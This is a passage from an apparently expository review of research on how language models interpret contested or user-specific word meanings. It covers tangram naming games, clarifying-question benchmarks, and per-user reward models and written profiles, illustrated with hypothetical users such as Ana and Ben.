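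*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) used a similar approach to label online comments. Instead of relying on the single label "toxic", its annotators judged separate traits, such as whether a comment implies something negative and whether it concerns a person or a group. They still disagreed, often because a comment had more than one defensible reading. So even after people break a contested word into separate traits, they may disagree about what a text says, and this disagreement is not about the word's meaning or their preferences.

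The replacement words can cause trouble too. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people see what a model had inferred from each of their choices and correct it. After someone chose a film, the model might suggest that they love emotional depth, and they could change "love" to "indifferent". In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, these corrections helped the model predict further choices. But the statements rely on phrases like "emotional depth", which people may understand differently. They are also all about preferences, so Ben could say how much he likes long letters, but not that he thinks a short one isn't formal.

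Philosophers have also criticised the method. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on what the disputed sentence means, don't cover every kind of verbal dispute. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* finds the ban helpful but objects that Chalmers assumes we control what our words mean. This is a practical worry for an assistant, because Ben may agree on Monday to use "formal-1" for letters without contractions but be using it for long letters again by Friday.

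Chalmers himself points out that the test fails when people run out of words. Two people can agree on every other fact about an action and still disagree about whether it is right. If they can't say "right", they will say "ought", and if they can't say that either, they still disagree but can no longer say so. Likewise, without "fair", Carla and Dev can still say that they disagree about who should work nights on their rota. If the assistant also bans "should" and they fall silent, it would be wrong to conclude that they only meant different things by a word.

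## Do current models notice and settle differences in meaning?

An assistant can ask Ben what he means by "formal" only if it notices that the word might mean more than one thing. People settle many such questions while they talk, as the pairs who named tangrams did. Researchers have had language models play the same naming games and counted how often models ask what a request means.

### Forty-five pairs of GPT-5

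In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people from an existing collection of spoken games. In each round, one player described one of 20 coloured tangram pieces and the other had to pick it out. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, and the players swapped roles after each success. The agents played by text and couldn't click on a piece, so the researchers gave each piece a two-letter tag and forbade the describer to mention it. The agents could look back over the whole game, including the pictures.

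The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds and the people in 99.8%. People also became much more efficient. They needed 3.9 turns per correct answer in their first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session, and near the end of a game they used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start. The agents needed about two turns throughout, and their content words per round fell only to about 90% of the starting number. Their turns averaged 59 words, compared with seven for people. A person might say "the batman", while an agent would describe a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". The agents also made more mistakes later in the game, when a shared history should have helped most.

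### Shared words without a shared history

Wang and colleagues then measured how often a turn contained at least one distinctive word or phrase that both partners used. About 98% of the agents' turns did, compared with about 20% of the people's. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the agents were far better than people at settling on shared names.

To check this, the researchers built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two real pairs. The rounds involved the same piece at about the same stage of the game, with similar numbers of turns and usually the same outcome. Both players therefore had experience describing the piece, but not with each other. If partners share words because they have agreed on them, artificial pairs should share fewer than real pairs.

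Among people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones, and the 21 artificial pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total. Among agents, 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs. The agents would have used much the same words with any partner, since both players were copies of one model describing the same shapes.

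Long turns also raise the figure. If each word has a 3% chance of matching one of the partner's, the chances of at least one match in seven words and in 59 words are

$$1-0.97^{7} \approx 0.19 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.97^{59} \approx 0.83$$

An assistant that fills its drafts with Ana's favourite phrases may not have learned what she means by them. A developer should check whether it would have written the same phrases for Ben.

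However, the control can't rule out small agreements between agents. Artificial pairs already score 98%, so real pairs have almost no room to score higher. A finer measure, the amount of shared wording the agents produced, did show a modest gap between real and artificial pairs in the middle of the games. The agents also had fewer chances than people to shorten their descriptions. Their games stopped as soon as a describer mentioned a tag, so a given piece came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. However, people started shortening their descriptions at the second mention.

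The study covers one model and one task, and the agents talked only to each other. All of them saw scenes from a single human game, and the instructions gave them no reason to be brief.

### When one of the partners is a person

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) paired GPT-5 with people and with itself. Partners described ten tangrams to each other five times each and learned after every turn whether the choice of tangram was right.

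| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

The rise from 56% to 99% suggests that the two copies learned from their shared history, even though their descriptions stayed long. This is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the lack of a difference in Wang's experiment.

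The pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 did much worse. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 didn't adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person again, it was not clearly more likely to reuse its last description if that description had worked than if it had failed. Jones and colleagues then instructed it to use comparisons, such as "leaping dancer", and to shorten them as the game went on. Descriptions in its pairs became as short as those in human pairs, but accuracy remained lower. Yet 59% of its partners thought they were talking to a person, so many users may not notice when an assistant isn't adapting to them.

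Those players couldn't discuss a description before choosing, but partners in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) could talk freely while they matched 12 baskets over four rounds. Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at about 85% and fell by about 15 points a round, partly because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Some people tried asking it questions and then gave up.

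Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies constantly checked that they understood each other, but this helped little. The matcher would repeat a whole description back, and some pairs ended every turn by asking for confirmation. Sometimes the describer answered the matcher's question properly and the matcher still chose the wrong basket.

Zeng and colleagues had turned off the model's reasoning so that it would reply quickly. In follow-up games with reasoning on, two copies of the model finished with 92% to 100% accuracy, compared with 77% in the main experiment. Part of the decline may therefore have come from turning reasoning off, though they ran each follow-up only once or twice. When they paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, final accuracy ranged from 8% to 63%.

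### Training a model to use shorter names

In 2024, Hua and Artzi reported that models could follow a partner's increasingly short names but didn't shorten their own. Two later projects tried to train models to shorten theirs too.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used software to find examples in 2,000 television scripts where a character mentioned something at length and later referred to it more briefly. They trained models to prefer the long form for the first mention, when the listener still needs the detail, and the brief form for the later one. The models also learned to write a marker before any repeated reference, which helped them treat first and later mentions differently.

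The main test was a word game in which a model described everyday objects six times each to a GPT-4o-mini listener, without naming them. After training, a small Gemma model shortened its descriptions from 42 characters to 31 over the game, and a small Llama model went from 48 to 42. Untrained models often made theirs longer. People's descriptions averaged 17 characters by the end, excluding the about 36% of people who kept changing their descriptions and had probably misunderstood the instructions.

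In a second test, the models completed replies to questions about public services. The trained Gemma used the more concise name in 121 of 481 cases, the original Gemma did in 45, and most of the rest were ties. Training barely changed either model's score on a test of general ability. But these tests of the trained models used other models as listeners and judges, so they don't show how well people would understand the shorter names.

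Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tested their models with people. They trained the models on simulated games, without new human conversations. At each turn, a speaker model wrote four descriptions of an image, and a listener model tried to identify the image from each one. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked over any that were longer or had failed.

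Over a game with photographs, the trained speaker's messages to human listeners became 41% shorter, while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end, listeners also responded faster to this speaker than to models that didn't adapt. Training rewarded both success and brevity, and both mattered. A speaker trained only for success made its messages 7% longer over the game, and one trained only for brevity left a simulated listener guessing almost at random.

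These results show that much of the failure to shorten names comes from ordinary training, not from a fixed limit of language models. But both projects trained the speaker, whereas an assistant has to interpret the speaker when Ana asks for a "formal" letter. The training also relies on the games having a right answer for every description. A training signal that penalizes every word could discourage an assistant from asking questions, unless it also accounts for the mistakes those questions prevent.

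### Settling a word when it matters

An assistant may not need a detailed lexicon for Ana if it can settle the meaning of a word with her whenever a mistake would matter. It could then store only a short note of the meaning they agreed on and the kind of letter it applies to.

People do much the same in conversation, as when the matcher asked about the diamond. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) lists the signs people use to check that they understand each other, including acknowledgements, relevant replies, continued attention and requests for clarification. If one of these signs suggests a misunderstanding, they can repair it straight away.

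How carefully people check that they understand each other depends on their purpose. Air traffic controllers may need perfect understanding, but two strangers chatting in a checkout line don't. Checking less saves effort but can leave misunderstandings unnoticed.

A designer can turn this into a rule. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the assistant has the wrong meaning, $p_1$ the chance that it would still be wrong after asking, $L$ the cost of a wrong letter and $c$ the cost of the question. The assistant should ask when

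$$(p_0 - p_1)L > c$$

Suppose a question would reduce the chance of a mistake from 30% to 5%, and Ana would spend four minutes editing a wrong letter. The question saves her a minute on average, so it is worth asking if she can answer it in less than a minute. For a letter to a court, $L$ is much larger, and a longer exchange would be justified.

But if the assistant stores nothing, Ana has to answer the same question every month, and a careless summary may lose what they agreed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) points out that most research on common ground keeps the whole conversation available to the model, whereas a personal agent has to compress it into memory for later sessions. A note that "Ana likes brief letters" would be true but would omit that she and the assistant had agreed that "formal" means "no contractions".

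### How often models ask

The proposal depends on models asking questions, which they have long done much less than people. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) compared models' replies with people's in the same conversations, including some between mental health supporters and the people they were helping. The models' replies were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a move that builds common ground, such as a clarifying or follow-up question. Zeng and colleagues describe later work by Shaikh's team on records of real chatbot use, which found that early failures to build common ground predicted worse conversations later.

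Models often fail to ask about ambiguity that they can recognise. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, although they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the task was to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding background passages from Wikipedia made them ask even less. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

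Newer models differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three of them 100 times each on office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models with published results, versions of GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. It alters 48 computer tasks by making the goal, context or restrictions of each one vague or leaving them out. It runs every model in four harnesses, the software that manages what a model sees and which tools it can use. Agents asked for information in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on the altered tasks in three harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. A developer can therefore change how often an assistant asks by changing only the harness.

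Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the restrictions were missing, the rate rose only from 0% to 3.2%, which suggests that agents asked questions in roughly 4% of those runs. The real gain might be smaller, because the estimate assumes that the user supplies everything the agent needs.

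An agent can easily notice when a request leaves out what to produce. It has much less reason to suspect an unstated rule, because the request looks complete without one. A hidden difference in meaning is like an unstated rule in this way, since Ana's request for a "formal" letter also looks complete.

No published tests of clarifying questions or naming games appear to cover models released in late 2026, such as those in the GPT-6 and Claude Fable families. Those models may do better or worse than these figures.

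### What a question costs

Telling a model to ask whenever it sees ambiguity creates other problems. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested this with a simulated user who had one particular interpretation in mind. GPT-5.4 answered factual questions, wrote database queries and drew charts. Averaged over the three kinds of task, the results were:

| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Turns | Accuracy | Conversations without a wrong assumption or a wasted question |
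|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.9 | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.45 | 3.3 | 63.8% | 23.9% |
| Detailed advice on when and what to ask | 0.76 | 2.1 | 67.6% | 38.8% |

With no instruction, GPT-5.4 usually guessed, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much the same. The simple instruction halved the wrong assumptions but added 1.4 turns. Many of the extra turns went to questions that were irrelevant or already answered. The detailed advice, which Dutta and colleagues derived from conversations on the same three kinds of task, removed about a fifth of the wrong assumptions and added only 0.2 turns.

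Asking questions hardly changed accuracy because the simulated user noticed and corrected every wrong assumption. The main benefit of asking was that the user saw fewer bad first attempts. Ana might not notice that her assistant has misunderstood "formal", so a question could help her more than it helped the simulated user.

A model can ask often and answer accurately without asking good questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) lowers a model's score for each extra turn. One reasoning model, K2-Think V2, was fairly accurate but scored far below zero because it took so many turns, while the older GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible score.

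Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also report that prompting alone led models to ask about everything or to ask vague questions. They train a model to ask by rewarding questions whose replies make the right answer more likely:

$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request, reply}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$$

A vague question such as "Could you tell me more?" gets little reward if the reply doesn't change the probability. A second reward trains the model when to ask, using labels that show which requests are ambiguous. The information both rewards need is harder to get for the meaning of "formal" than for a factual question. A developer might treat the letter Ana finally sends as the right answer, but she may have sent it without noticing a problem.

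### Can people tell which words are unclear?

People tend to assume that others share their meanings, so they may not know which of their words need settling in conversation. Ana may still recognise the problem if someone asks her about it. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call a description "soft" if people can reasonably interpret it in several ways, as with the "originality" of an essay. In their study, people broadly agreed on which descriptions were softer. The descriptions they ranked as softer also drew more varied interpretations, and their ratings changed predictably after clarification. Their system, AttriFy, estimates how soft a description is and uses the estimate to decide whether to ask for clarification. It then turns the agreed meaning into a small program that the user can inspect and change.

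This partly answers the objection, because the assistant can raise the question without waiting for Ana. But ranking descriptions for a researcher is easier than noticing a vague word while writing a request. Su and Cardie found a similar gap in models.

Ana may also be unable to say what she means in advance. Holter and colleagues note that people sometimes discover a distinction only after they see their description applied. Showing her a short draft and a long one would be better than asking her to define "formal".

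The assistant still has to decide which words to ask about. One method has the model guess the user's meaning several times and ask only if the guesses differ enough. Dutta and colleagues tried this with eight guesses per request, and GPT-5.4's wrong assumptions fell only from 0.95 to 0.94 per conversation. One possible reason, which they didn't test, is that the model makes the same guess eight times even when real users would mean different things, so the method doesn't prompt it to ask.

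### A model as the first guess about a new user

There is some evidence that models produce too few of these differences. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used ten small open models to simulate groups of people. The models chose colours for 199 words and answered questions about animals and politicians like those Marti and colleagues had asked people. To vary the simulated people, the researchers made the models' answers more random, gave the models invented identities or put unrelated text before the question.

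No model matched the variety humans showed for colours, and only a few matched it for animals and politicians. Models further trained on human or AI preferences generally showed less variety than similar models without that training. For animals and politicians, this training lowered by about 8 percentage points the estimated chance that a simulated group held more than one concept of a word.

More randomness didn't solve the problem. Two simulated people often disagreed as much as two real people, but their answers rarely formed distinct groups with different concepts. People also vary more in their concepts of politicians than of animals, and the models mostly didn't reproduce this difference. For an assistant, the distinct groups matter more than the amount of disagreement, because it has to account for some users sharing Ana's meaning of "formal" and others sharing Ben's.

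The models had only 7 billion parameters, and far larger ones may behave differently. Durstewitz's word-association test of Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests the same conclusion, but it didn't simulate separate people.

A model can still make a reasonable first guess about a new user, because a guess near the average suits many people. But its estimates of how much users differ are poor. Suppose an assistant correctly guesses that "short" means 150 words on average, but assumes a standard deviation of 30 words, based on a model's simulated users, when the real figure is 60. It will then expect only about one user in 740 to mean 60 words or fewer, instead of one in 15, and will adjust too slowly to those users.

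A designer could avoid this error by taking the starting meaning from the model but measuring how much meanings vary among real users. Until there are enough users to measure, the assistant should assume more variety than the model produces and give more weight to a new user's first corrections.

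## What learning per user gains and what it costs

An assistant can store what it learns from Ana's corrections as a list of numbers that a network computes from her past choices, as her own weights on reward components that all users share, or as a written profile that a language model processes with each request. Nearly all such systems learn what a user prefers rather than what the user means by a word, but they still provide evidence about how much feedback a personal model needs and what can go wrong with one.

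### A vector, a mixture or a written profile

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning, or VPL. A network called the encoder turns a user's recorded choices into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the user, and a second network uses the vector to score replies. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write user $i$'s reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ as

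$$r_i(x,y) = R\big(e(x,y);\, Q(D_i)\big)$$

Here $D_i$ is the record of the user's choices, $Q$ is the encoder, and $e(x,y)$ is a numerical representation of the prompt and the reply. Training adds noise to the vectors to make the second network more likely to give sensible scores for users unlike those it was trained on.

LoRe itself uses a weighted mixture:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\, R_b(x,y)$$

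Each $R_b$ is a reward component learned from everybody's choices, and $w_{ib}$ is the share of that component in user $i$'s reward. For a new user, the system keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights. If one component favoured letters without contractions and another favoured length, Ana might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and Ben 0.5 and 0.5. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so fitting the reward of a user who dislikes length would require a component that favours brevity. PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, uses the same kind of sum but allows negative weights.

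A written profile describes a user in sentences instead of numbers. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents MyScholarQA, a research assistant that works this way. A language model goes through papers that a researcher has picked and writes statements about the researcher's knowledge, writing style and beliefs. It then uses these statements to suggest ways to tailor each report.

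### Different weights, same meanings

Some personal reward models describe their features in words. *FaST* (2025) defines each feature with a question, such as "How much does the choice adopt an educational or instructive tone?" Ana and Ben can care about that tone to different degrees, but the question is the same for both.

LoRe and PReF learn their components from data, and the components have no names. PReF used GPT-4 to name its components afterwards by comparing the replies that scored highest and lowest on each. One label was "Informal vs. Formal". That label describes a pattern in many users' choices, so it doesn't show what any one user means by "formal".

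Developers could use the same formulas to learn word meanings by asking Ana which of two letters is more formal instead of which she prefers. Her weights would then describe what she means by "formal". None of these projects trained on such answers, so their accuracy figures don't apply to word meanings. Their finding that a few answers can be enough might apply, but only if people's meanings also differ in a small number of ways.

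### How much a few choices reveal

Bose and colleagues tested how well their method predicts which of two replies a new user will choose, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Users | Choices from each new user | One model for everyone | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 643 people rating chatbots (PRISM data) | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |
| 20 people rating summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
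| 1,000 simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |

The gain of 10 percentage points on PRISM is surprisingly large, because four either-or choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user. Most of the information must come from the shared components, and the new user's choices only select a mixture of them. Partial pooling has the same advantage over a private lexicon.

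The Reddit raters gave over 12 times as many choices each, but the gain was only 2.4 points. One likely reason is that they had less to disagree about. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured disagreement in three datasets, including the Reddit summaries:

| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% differed from the majority |
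|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposite tastes | 100% | 98% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models | 87% | 16% |
| Reddit summaries | Five people | 49% | 27% |

A majority vote matched 81% to 87% of the choices made by each of the five Reddit raters, which leaves little for a personal model to improve. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise, but Dong and colleagues had no measure of how consistent the raters were. The two datasets with the most disagreement are artificial.

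In another test of PReF, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices from which the system learned their weights, then 15 more between GPT-4o's usual reply and a personalised version. They picked the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The test did not compare these replies with ones tailored to other people, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

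Choosing questions carefully greatly reduces the number a user has to answer. PReF selects the pair of replies that would reveal the most about a user's weights. In tests with simulated answers, 15 pairs chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. VPL performed slightly better than PReF after five answers from a simulated user, but it stopped improving after ten, while PReF kept improving.

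### The gap that better knowledge could close

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can tell what a particular person wants from an answer. They used 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of that user's requirements. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the requirements and one that avoided them, and each reward model had to pick the answer that met them.

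Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in any subject area, 75.94%. It had written the answers but had no access to the user's profile when judging them. The score therefore measures how often general judgement happens to match a person's requirements, not how well a model learns about that person. Differences in quality may also have made some of the preferred answers easier to identify, since human raters scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on five-point scales for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

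When Ma and colleagues gave a judge model the user's actual requirements, its preferences matched human ratings on 97.5% of the pairs, an upper bound they describe as near-perfect. Knowing what the user wants could therefore add more than 20 points, but adding the user's past questions to the input made standard reward models less accurate. Their accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of likely requirements.

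*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models choose personalised replies for invented users. Models chose better when they had an explicit written profile of the user, but they did no better with items retrieved from the user's history than with no personal information. Even with the profile, the best models chose correctly on only about 70% of the hardest pairs of replies, and human judges agreed only moderately on those pairs.

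### Does learning carry over to new users?

A developer might hope that training an assistant on some users will make it better at adapting to others. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea using written instructions in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*. They gave a fixed language model an instruction for turning a user's past answers into a short profile, and had a program repeatedly rewrite the instruction to improve results across a group of training users. They then tested the best version on 200 new users in each of two tasks, sorting items into categories and predicting ratings.

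The improved instruction did no better than the handwritten one it started from, or than one developed with mismatched data, in which each user's profile came from someone else's history. Byrne and colleagues conclude that the program had polished the wording and fitted the instruction too closely to a small group, instead of learning how to adapt to people.

They go further and argue, on weaker evidence, that the score guiding the program couldn't distinguish a user's own history from a stranger's. In the sorting task, the two scores differed by 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 11.7), so the 30 users tested were too few to rule out a moderate effect. The experiment also used only one model. It doesn't contradict LoRe's results, because LoRe learns numerical components from users' choices rather than a general instruction.

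In the rating task, showing the model the user's own most relevant past ratings worked better than any written profile. It lowered the average error by 0.175 points compared with the improved instruction. Ratings, like the word "short", can mean different things to different people, since one person's four stars may be another's five. Past ratings show where a person draws the line between scores, which a summary such as "a generous reviewer" leaves out.

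This also helps explain why history helped here but not in the tests by Ma and Tao. Byrne and colleagues retrieved the user's earlier answers to the same kind of question, while Ma and Tao supplied past questions or material the user was interested in. For Ana's assistant, ten letters she has marked as formal or not formal would probably be more useful than a thousand old emails. Other factors also matter. When Dong and colleagues gave a small, older model a user's three most relevant past choices, its accuracy was close to chance.

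### Models as stand-ins for users

Most of the gains so far have been measured with simulated users or model judges. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a major 2025 language-technology conference and found that only two included studies with real end users.

Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 researchers who used MyScholarQA for their own questions. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggested actions and parts of reports that they judged. The team sorted the complaints by type and asked four language models to predict whether a user had liked or disliked each item. The models had the same context as the users, plus six worked examples.

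None of the four judges did better than always guessing "liked", which was right about two-thirds of the time because the test included two liked items for every disliked one. A better prompt or a specially trained judge might do better. But if a developer tunes a personal assistant until a model judge approves, these results give little reason to expect that Ana will approve too.

### What does "likes concise answers" mean?

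Written profiles have a special problem because the assistant interprets them using its own word meanings. Suppose Ana's profile contains the line "likes concise answers". If "concise" means about 60 words to Ana but usually means 150 to the assistant, its replies may become shorter and still be more than twice as long as she wants. A new underlying model may also interpret the same line differently.

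The most common fault in MyScholarQA's profiles (27.6%) was using terms, definitions or details that didn't fit the user's field. Another 17.9% involved claims true of some of a user's papers but not of the user in general. A note about "formal" based only on Ana's letters to her landlord would have this second fault.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* offers some evidence that people's choices can reveal more than their descriptions. PRISM participants had written their own instructions for a chatbot. A model judge preferred replies that followed those instructions over standard replies 61.9% of the time. It preferred PReF's replies over standard ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from each user. But many of those answers also came from models playing the participants, so the result may be weak evidence about the people themselves. The participants may also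 have left things out of their instructions.

Written feedback can work well when models produce it. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) replaced numerical rewards with comments on how to improve each answer, which raised scores by 6.0%. A feedback model wrote the comments using the user's profile and the user's own account of the question. It was trained with rewards for comments that led the answering model to make better revisions. Ana has had no such training, so when she writes "too informal", the assistant may not make the change she has in mind.

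A profile can avoid much of this problem by storing examples with each word. The assistant could keep a 60-word reply that Ana called concise and a 140-word reply that she didn't. It would still have to judge which features of those replies mattered, but it would no longer depend entirely on its own sense of "concise".

### Lower safety scores and irrelevant memories

Personal training can also damage abilities unrelated to the user's tastes. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. The large losses came from training on the two artificial datasets, while training on the Reddit raters' choices changed little. The losses may therefore be smaller for real users, but the Reddit data are a weak test because they come from five people who mostly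 agree with each other.

Stored information about a user can affect answers even without further training. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 422 open-ended questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who asks. Four language models answered the questions with and without a line about the user's age, occupation, disability or another personal attribute. Another model labelled each step of their written reasoning by the kind of value it relied on, such as preventing harm or attending to feelings.

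One of their measures lines up the two sequences of labels as closely as possible and calculates

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{mismatches in the best alignment}}{\text{steps in the longer sequence}}$$

If the reasoning goes from "protective, protective, practical" to "personal, protective, practical", the drift is 1/3. Adding meaningless filler to the question did not significantly increase drift beyond the variation between repeated answers, but adding any type of personal attribute did in all four models. The effects ranged from about 0.75 to 0.98 standard deviations in the two most affected models and from 0.35 to 0.49 in the other two.

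The final answers often remained plausible, so a user might not notice the drift, although people rated the answers as less helpful. Extra training reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it, and sometimes affected other abilities. Fang and colleagues tested personal attributes, not word meanings, but a note about how Ana uses "formal" could have a similar effect if the assistant adds it to every prompt, including her questions about medicine or money. Retrieving the note only when she uses the word could reduce that risk.

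### Standards that change during grading

A stored meaning can also go out of date. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals use a tool that turns a user's standards into automatic checks. The professionals had a language model pick out names from tweets. They described what a good answer should be like, graded sample outputs, and received checks that matched their grades as closely as possible.

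In a study by Shankar and colleagues, users' standards changed as they graded a model's outputs. Two users began with a rule that everything the model extracted had to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to accept an answer if most of the items were proper nouns. Others added rules when they met new kinds of mistake. The researchers call this criteria drift. People need standards to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what those standards are.

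One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, although they no longer thought it was bad. An assistant that looked for consistent grades would have treated those two as especially reliable.

All nine users in the study also had a rule against hashtags in the output, but at least two meant different things by it. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model should not extract Nike at all. Another wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. Both received the same check, which only looked for the sign. It matched the second user's grades but not the first's. More grades didn't help, because every version of the check the tool tried had the same fault.

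Data from nine people doing one unfamiliar task can't show how quickly Ana's meaning of an everyday word would change, but any change would make a long feedback history misleading. Suppose she has given 20 signals that "short" means 60 words and then begins to mean 120. After five new signals, a plain average of all 25 would still be only 72 words. The assistant could date its examples and ask her about the word when new feedback conflicts with old, rather than discounting all old feedback.

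### Private style words and protective words

No user should be able to change what their assistant means by words that protect other people, such as "harm" and "consent". Those who favour learning per user can accept this and reply that most feedback doesn't involve such words. If Ana's assistant learns an odd meaning of "formal" or "concise", this mainly affects Ana, who can correct it. They would therefore let each user shape the meanings of style words and keep shared definitions for protective words.

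Two lists of words would not be enough, though. The simulated users in P-SOUPS differed only in the expertise, amount of information and style they wanted, yet training on their choices lowered safety scores. A developer also has to keep the personal reward from affecting the shared rules. For example, a fixed check could first reject unsafe replies, and the system could then use Ana's reward to choose among the rest.

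Applying the shared rule before the personal meaning would also help when a style word affects safety information. If Ana asks for concise instructions for giving a child medicine, her usual 60 words may leave no room for the maximum dose. The shared rule should require the maximum dose, and her meaning of "concise" should apply to the rest of the instructions.

Supporters of learning per user also want people to be able to see and correct what an assistant has stored about them. MyScholarQA's users could edit or switch off any line of their profile, and many wanted more control. But reviewing a profile took about 45 minutes in interviews where participants thought aloud, and few people would do that regularly. A profile stored as a vector would be even harder to check because users can't interpret its numbers.

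Even a careful reader can approve a line in a profile that the assistant will misapply. Ana may leave "prefers formal letters" in her profile because it is true in her sense of "formal", while the assistant continues to interpret the word in Ben's sense. She would be more likely to notice the difference if the profile also included a letter that the assistant would classify as formal.
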